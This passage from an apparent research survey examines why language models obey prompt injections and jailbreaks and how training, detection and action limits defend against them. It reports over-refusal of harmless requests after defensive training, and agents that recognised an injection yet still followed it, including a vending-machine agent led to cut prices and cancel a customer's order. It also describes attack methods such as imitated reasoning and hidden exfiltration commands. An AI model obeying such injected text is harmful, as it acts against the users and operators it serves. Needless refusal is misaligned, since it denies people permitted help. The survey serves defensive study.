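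Even in a regression that controlled for the claimed source, a user score 10 percentage points higher went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. The probe therefore picks up something beyond the explicit claim. But all 1,000 trials used the same model and the same command, so the relationship may not hold for other models or commands.

### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

The probe scores come from activations computed before the model writes anything, so they are useful for prediction. But a score can predict success without causing it. For example, text that claims to come from the user might raise the user score and separately make the command seem more relevant to the task.

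The style test is an experiment, so it shows that something about the rewriting makes the attack fail. The lower reasoning score may not be the cause, because the rewriting changed the text itself. The new version may have sounded less definite or looked less like text the model usually continues from.

A finer version of the test addresses this in part. Ye and colleagues removed one aspect of the style at a time, which gave reasoning scores of 75, 65, 60 and 42 percent and success rates of 58, 42, 42 and 26 percent. Some rewrites therefore changed the wording with little effect on either number, so rewriting does not by itself defeat the attack. (The paper presents these as results for gpt-oss-20b. Its starting success rate of 61 percent matches the average over all the models, though, and it reports more than 80 percent for gpt-oss-20b elsewhere.)

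They also pooled the 626 attempts using original and fully rewritten imitations, and found that success rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90 percent in the group with the highest. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the originals had both higher scores and higher success. Pooling them with the rewritten versions would produce a rising curve even if the score made no difference within either set.

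A more direct experiment would keep the text the same and shift the model's activations on it from the user direction towards the tool direction, as in activation steering. If the model then stopped obeying the command, the case for a causal role would be much stronger. The experiment would also need random shifts of the same size for comparison.

Role confusion may contribute to obedience, but it cannot be enough on its own. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text under tool tags had a user score of 85 percent, yet hidden commands without imitated reasoning almost never succeeded. The scores come from ordinary chat messages, however, and hidden commands may score lower. Ye and colleagues would attribute the failures to the model having memorised what common attacks look like. That is plausible, and it would mean that obedience depends at least on the role the model assigns to the text and on whether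 it recognises the text as an attack.

### Competition for attention

A second line of research looks at where the model attends. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how much attention the last token of a prompt pays to the original instruction. For head $h$ in layer $l$, this is the sum of the attention shares of the instruction's tokens:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

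$I$ is the set of tokens in the instruction, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of attention on token $i$. In certain heads, attention moved from the original instruction to the injected one, a shift called the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also left less attention on the original instruction.

However, harmless text can also draw attention away from an instruction. Suppose the user's instruction has a total unnormalised weight of 3 and the web page has a total weight of 1, so the instruction receives 75 percent of the attention. An injected sentence with a weight of 4 would reduce that to 37.5 percent, but so would a longer, harmless page with a total weight of 5.

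The ambiguity matters in practice. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method on the same five models, which have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The method separated attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly on short, single-turn prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On AgentDojo, where agents do tasks such as banking and read long tool outputs, the AUROC was 0.57, close to chance.

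In one of the models, about 42 percent of the heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention when the AgentDojo input contained an attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. A classifier trained on AgentDojo that could use shifts in both directions reached an average AUROC of 0.94. So injections seem to change attention in agents, but not always by drawing it away from the instruction. The evidence is limited because the AgentDojo data contained only 51 samples for training and testing combined.

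These studies only observe attention. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) blocked it to test its effect on the model's behavior. In 28 AgentDojo cases where an injection had succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B, they set attention on the injected text to zero in some of the layers and checked whether the model's tool calls still followed the injection.

| Layers with blocked attention | Cases that changed |
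|---|---|
| 3–27 (early control layers) | 4 of 28 |
| 31–47 | 9 of 28 |
| 51–63 (late layers) | 3 of 28 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the injected text takes control in layers 31 to 47. Blocking a wider range of early layers did have less effect, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter. Even if all four cases that changed in the early layers also changed in the middle ones, the two conditions would differ in only five cases. If both ranges mattered equally, all five would still change under the same condition about one time in 16.

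Even with a larger sample, the test could not explain why the model treats the injected text as an instruction. Blocking attention to a passage in every layer would stop the model from obeying it, but also from using it as information. The result therefore suggests only where the injected text has its effect. In 19 of the 28 cases, blocking the middle layers was not enough, perhaps because other tokens had already copied the command's content in earlier layers.

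Role confusion could be one reason why injected text attracts attention. If some heads attend to instructions from the user, an injected command whose activations resemble those of user text could have keys that better match these heads' queries. This would combine the two accounts, but it is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by shifting the command's activations towards the tool direction, as in the steering experiment above, and measuring the attention that the command receives.

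### Recognising an injection and obeying it

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) measured both kinds of signal in the same two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts and scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table gives the AUROC for three of its five detectors.

| What the detector measures | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
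|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Resemblance to system text, using a role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Presence of an injection, using a probe trained to detect it | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The attention and role signals were both stronger in successful attacks, as the two accounts predict, but the signal from the probe for the presence of an injection was weaker. Gupta and Tembey suggest that subtler injections are more likely to influence the answer because they are harder for the model to recognise and therefore to reject.

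This supports the earlier findings on newer models, but it is still a correlation. The successful attacks may also have differed in wording from the failed ones. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had failed at first and succeeded only after the researchers strengthened the text, so a detector could partly be responding to the additions. The prompts also marked the boundary between the task and the outside content very clearly, which may be why the attention signal did so much better here than on AgentDojo's long tool outputs.

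A model does not always reject an injection it has recognised. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues (2026), who examined 634 steps in which an agent had read an injection and a probe on its activations had detected it. In 47 percent of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not defend against it. In another 31 percent, it did not discuss the risk.

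Role confusion alone does not easily explain the first group. A model that describes a passage as a risk has evidently detected a problem with it. It might still encode the passage as the user's words, since a user can also ask for something risky. Or it might correctly encode the passage as tool output but give that fact too little weight, which is the second explanation the behavioural studies left open. Measuring the injected text's role scores in these same steps would help distinguish these two possibilities.

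## What makes a model steadier under rewording and hostile text?

Training can make a model much harder to sway with irrelevant hints or hostile commands, but it may also make the model respond less to text it should use. In one comparison, training that reduced the effect of wrong hints reduced the effect of correct hints about as much. In some tests of models from 2026, almost no prompt injections succeed, while in others persistent attackers still get through. Limits on what an agent may do remain useful because they hold even when the model follows an injected command.

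### Changes to the prompt

A simple remedy for prompt sensitivity is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Of the three invented models in the section on wording, Models B and C each averaged 75 percent over four prompts. A vote over those prompts would raise both to 100 percent, because both answer each question correctly in three of the four wordings. Model A would stay at 75 percent, because it gets question 4 wrong in every wording.

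Voting across wordings cannot correct an error that most of them produce, and it can lower accuracy. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 40 percent of wordings, a majority vote over three independently chosen wordings is right only 35 percent of the time. Voting also requires running the model several times for each answer. It gives little protection against prompt injection, because rewording the user's request leaves the injected text in place.

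Another remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt, which lowered sensitivity to the template in every model that Qin and colleagues tested. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples also strengthen instructions to refuse harmful requests. They used two instructions, one giving the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant and the other giving it the task of responding safely. They paired each instruction with either three ordinary questions and answers or three refusals. They combined 520 harmful requests with six known jailbreaks and had another model classify the answers. The table gives the percentage classified as safe.

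| Model | No instruction | Role | Role and ordinary examples | Role and refusals | Task | Task and ordinary examples | Task and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
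| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Both instructions helped every model when used alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen the role instruction and weaken the task instruction, but their results support only the weakening well. Their average gain of about 2 points for the role instruction excludes the reasoning model, while their average loss of 6.6 to 8.7 points for the task instruction includes it. Over all five models, ordinary examples changed the role instruction's results by 0.1 points and refusals by −0.9 points. Averages over four benchmarks were also slightly negative for the role instruction.

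They attribute the losses to attention dilution, since the examples draw attention away from the instruction. But examples also draw attention away from a role instruction, so dilution alone does not explain why the two differ. They also tested only one wording of each instruction, so the difference may come from those wordings.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a prompt with an irrelevant addition as it would treat the prompt alone. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this training. Both start from a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $x'$, which adds a user's support for a wrong answer or jailbreak text.

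Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. The model answers the clean prompt, and its answer $y$ becomes the target for the wrapped one:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x').$$

If the addition lowers the probability of $y$ to 0.2, the loss is 1.61. When training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream instead. It minimises the average squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, over all layers $l$ and token positions $t$:

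$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training at every position was unstable.

The idea for ACT came from activation patching. In Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues replaced the wrapped prompt's activations with the clean prompt's at every layer and position. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Patching a single layer raised the rate to 65 percent. ACT trains the weights to produce similar activations without patching.

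The table shows results, in percent, for two of the five models. Irpan and colleagues trained models separately against suggestions and against jailbreaks, and the last two columns come from the jailbreak training.

| Model | Training | Wrong suggestions resisted | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
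| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of 105 harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this loss of helpfulness to how they selected the training settings, and expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce it.

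The two methods also changed the models differently. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the model learned to resist suggestions and answer more consistently, even though its activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. This counts against Liu and Chu's claim that distance between activations makes models sensitive to wording, although adding a hint to a prompt is different from paraphrasing it.

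Consistency helps only if the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied consistency training to models that were already sycophantic, and the models became more sycophantic.

### Correct hints lose their effect too

A model should resist wrong hints but still use information in its prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether BCT, ACT and two newer methods achieve this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One newer method, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches attention patterns. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing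 the hinted answer as often with the hint as without it.

They added hints to questions that the models had answered wrongly without a hint. Each hint named either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of these questions before training, and far less often afterward. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method and model.

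This outcome is unsurprising, because ignoring the hint minimises all of these losses. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints were correct, and 144 of those contradicted Gemma's own answer, which BCT used as the target. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that took the hint's correctness into account. Models trained on these targets kept more of their response to correct hints but also followed more wrong ones.

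Ignoring these hints may not be a defect. They gave no reasons, and their wording was the same whether they were right or wrong. In the training data they were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than a random choice among four options, so Bayes' rule does not justify following them. A fairer test would vary the reliability of the source, as Shapira and colleagues did, and their results suggest a trade-off between resisting users and accepting reliable claims.

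The effect of training depends on the hint's position. When training always placed the hint before the question, ACT reduced Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints by 82 percent if they came before the answer options, but by only 17 percent if hints of similar strength came after them. Training BCT with hints in four positions extended its effect to hints at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the effect on hints at the front.

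The mechanism that carries hints to the answer also survived the training, which seems only to have reduced the hints' influence. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors by patching a few attention heads known to carry hints, while patching random heads corrected at most 12 percent.

Other training objectives may do better. Gupta and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning study that rewarded models for correct answers and made half the hints correct. The models kept their performance when the hint was right. Unlike consistency training, this approach requires questions with known answers.

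### Training on conflicts between instructions

An agent that has to read a web page can't ignore the text added to its context. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, compared language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training a model to follow lower-ranked instructions when they fit the higher-ranked ones and to ignore them otherwise. Willison notes in a blog post about the paper, also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy*, that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and refusing them may serve the user worse, so Wallace and colleagues did not have the model refuse them all.

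The original version had three levels and used artificial conflicts to train GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the hierarchy to five levels. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the version that OpenAI now uses, with the order system, developer, user, tool. They state the rule formally. Let $C_i$ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions from role $i$, and $B_i$ the set of answers still allowed after considering that role. Then

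$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one answer is in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the operator requires English, the user asks for fewer than 50 words, and a web page demands French, the model gives a short answer in English. It ignores the web page's instruction because it conflicts with the operator's.

Taken literally, the rule doesn't stop every injection. In the tomato page example from the previous section, a summary in verse satisfies both the user's request and the page's "Answer in verse", so the rule lets the page's author choose the style. A hidden command to send a file elsewhere might not contradict the user's request either. The rule excludes such commands only if the model also infers what the user did not ask for, or if a higher-ranked instruction forbids obeying tool output.

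To train GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a trusted instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and an empty slot for an attack. A second model, without safety training, filled the slot by trying attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them based on the results. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's answer followed the trusted instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that did.

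A model could earn a high reward on many of these tasks by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Leaving these requests out raised average robustness from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but lowered the helpfulness score from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

With the full training set, average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. In OpenAI's summary of the side effects, under the heading "No capability regressions", scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate in chats against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

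The training also made defences in the prompt less useful. For example, repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of capability. For the trained model, such defences brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and some made it less robust.

Later in 2026, OpenAI extended the approach by training the attacker as well. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that earns rewards for successful injections and a group of defending models that earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks based on fake reasoning, apparently similar to those Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. These attacks reached success rates of 95 percent or more against GPT-5.1, but succeed less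 than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop fits Ye and colleagues' expectation that models would learn to detect this attack, but it does not show that models now encode roles correctly.

### Separate encoding and detection

Role tags mark only the edges of a message. Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to mark every token instead, by adding a learned role vector to its embedding:

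$$h_i = e(\text{token}_i) + s(\text{role}_i).$$

A command on a web page would then start with a different activation from the same words in a user's message. This gives the model a clearer signal, but the later layers must still learn to use it. The style of the text could outweigh the role vector, as it outweighs the tags, if it pushes activations strongly in the direction that marks user text.

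Another approach leaves the model's weights alone and looks for signs of an attack in its activations. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, collected the activations of many prompts at each layer into a three-dimensional array, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and activation entry $k$. They approximated the array by a sum of 20 products:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}.$$

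The method summarises each prompt in 20 numbers, $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n20}$, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models tested, often from the early layers onwards.

Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifiers as a defence. When the estimate at a layer exceeded 0.7, they skipped that layer for the current prompt. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal training removed, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Skipping whole layers blocked 78 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention parts blocked 61 and disrupted 8.

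A false-positive rate of 6 percent is high for a public service. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts contain 100 jailbreaks and 99,900 harmless prompts. At these rates the defence would block 78 jailbreaks and disrupt 5,994 harmless answers, or about 77 harmless answers for every jailbreak blocked.

The figure of 78 may also overstate how well the method works. The study counted garbled text as a successful defence, and it does not report how often the same jailbreaks succeeded without skipping, so some might have failed anyway. The test did not include attacks optimised by computer against the model. Detection may also be weakest for the attacks that matter most, since Gupta and Tembey's probe for injections did worse on successful attacks than on failed ones.

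Some interventions on activations, such as the capping that limits persona drift, do not need to detect an attack at all.

### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, but a real attacker can change tactics after each failure. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks can get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

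After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted every attack in a fixed OpenAI test of prompt injection, up from 44 percent, but people could still attack it successfully. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks, down from 36.2 percent before training. Adding a second copy of the model to check the answers reduced this to 7.1 percent. The two tests used different tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

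The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6 and 63 percent, so attempts were not independent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Still, the success rate after 100 attempts was 13 times the rate for a single attempt.

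The table lists published results for later models. Gray Swan's results come from its own test, and developers reported the other results for their own models.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without extra safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
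| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% of attempts |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That headline is optimistic, since even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. They are not a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the testers missed. For an earlier browser product, Anthropic used an automated attacker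 that combined techniques already known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may not cover new techniques.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar limitation, because the model was trained on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested against it. The test used new environments, but a different attacker might find other weaknesses. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, though. It found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13 percent for human attackers.

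We can't use these figures to rank the developers because each used different tests. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents as of spring 2026. Anthropic's document covered four settings and, for three of them, showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks on connected apps, and Google's had no injection test.

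### Limits on what an agent may do

Unlike every defence so far, limiting a model's actions does not depend on how the model processes its context. If an agent that summarises web pages has no tool for sending data, a hidden command to send a private file will fail even if the model tries to obey it. Such an attack needs the agent to read untrusted text, have access to the file and have a way to send it out, so removing any one of these stops the attack.

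Limits on an agent's actions can reduce the damage from an attack even when they don't prevent it. In a real attack described by OpenAI, GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. If the software enforces the minimum price, no prompt can push the price lower, and a higher minimum would have reduced the loss. The software could also have required a person to approve large price cuts.

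The cancelled order is harder to prevent this way, because an agent that handles orders must sometimes cancel them. The software could check that the request comes from the customer who placed the order, but such checks can't cover every permitted action. Limits also don't prevent false or harmful text in an answer, and each one makes the agent less useful.
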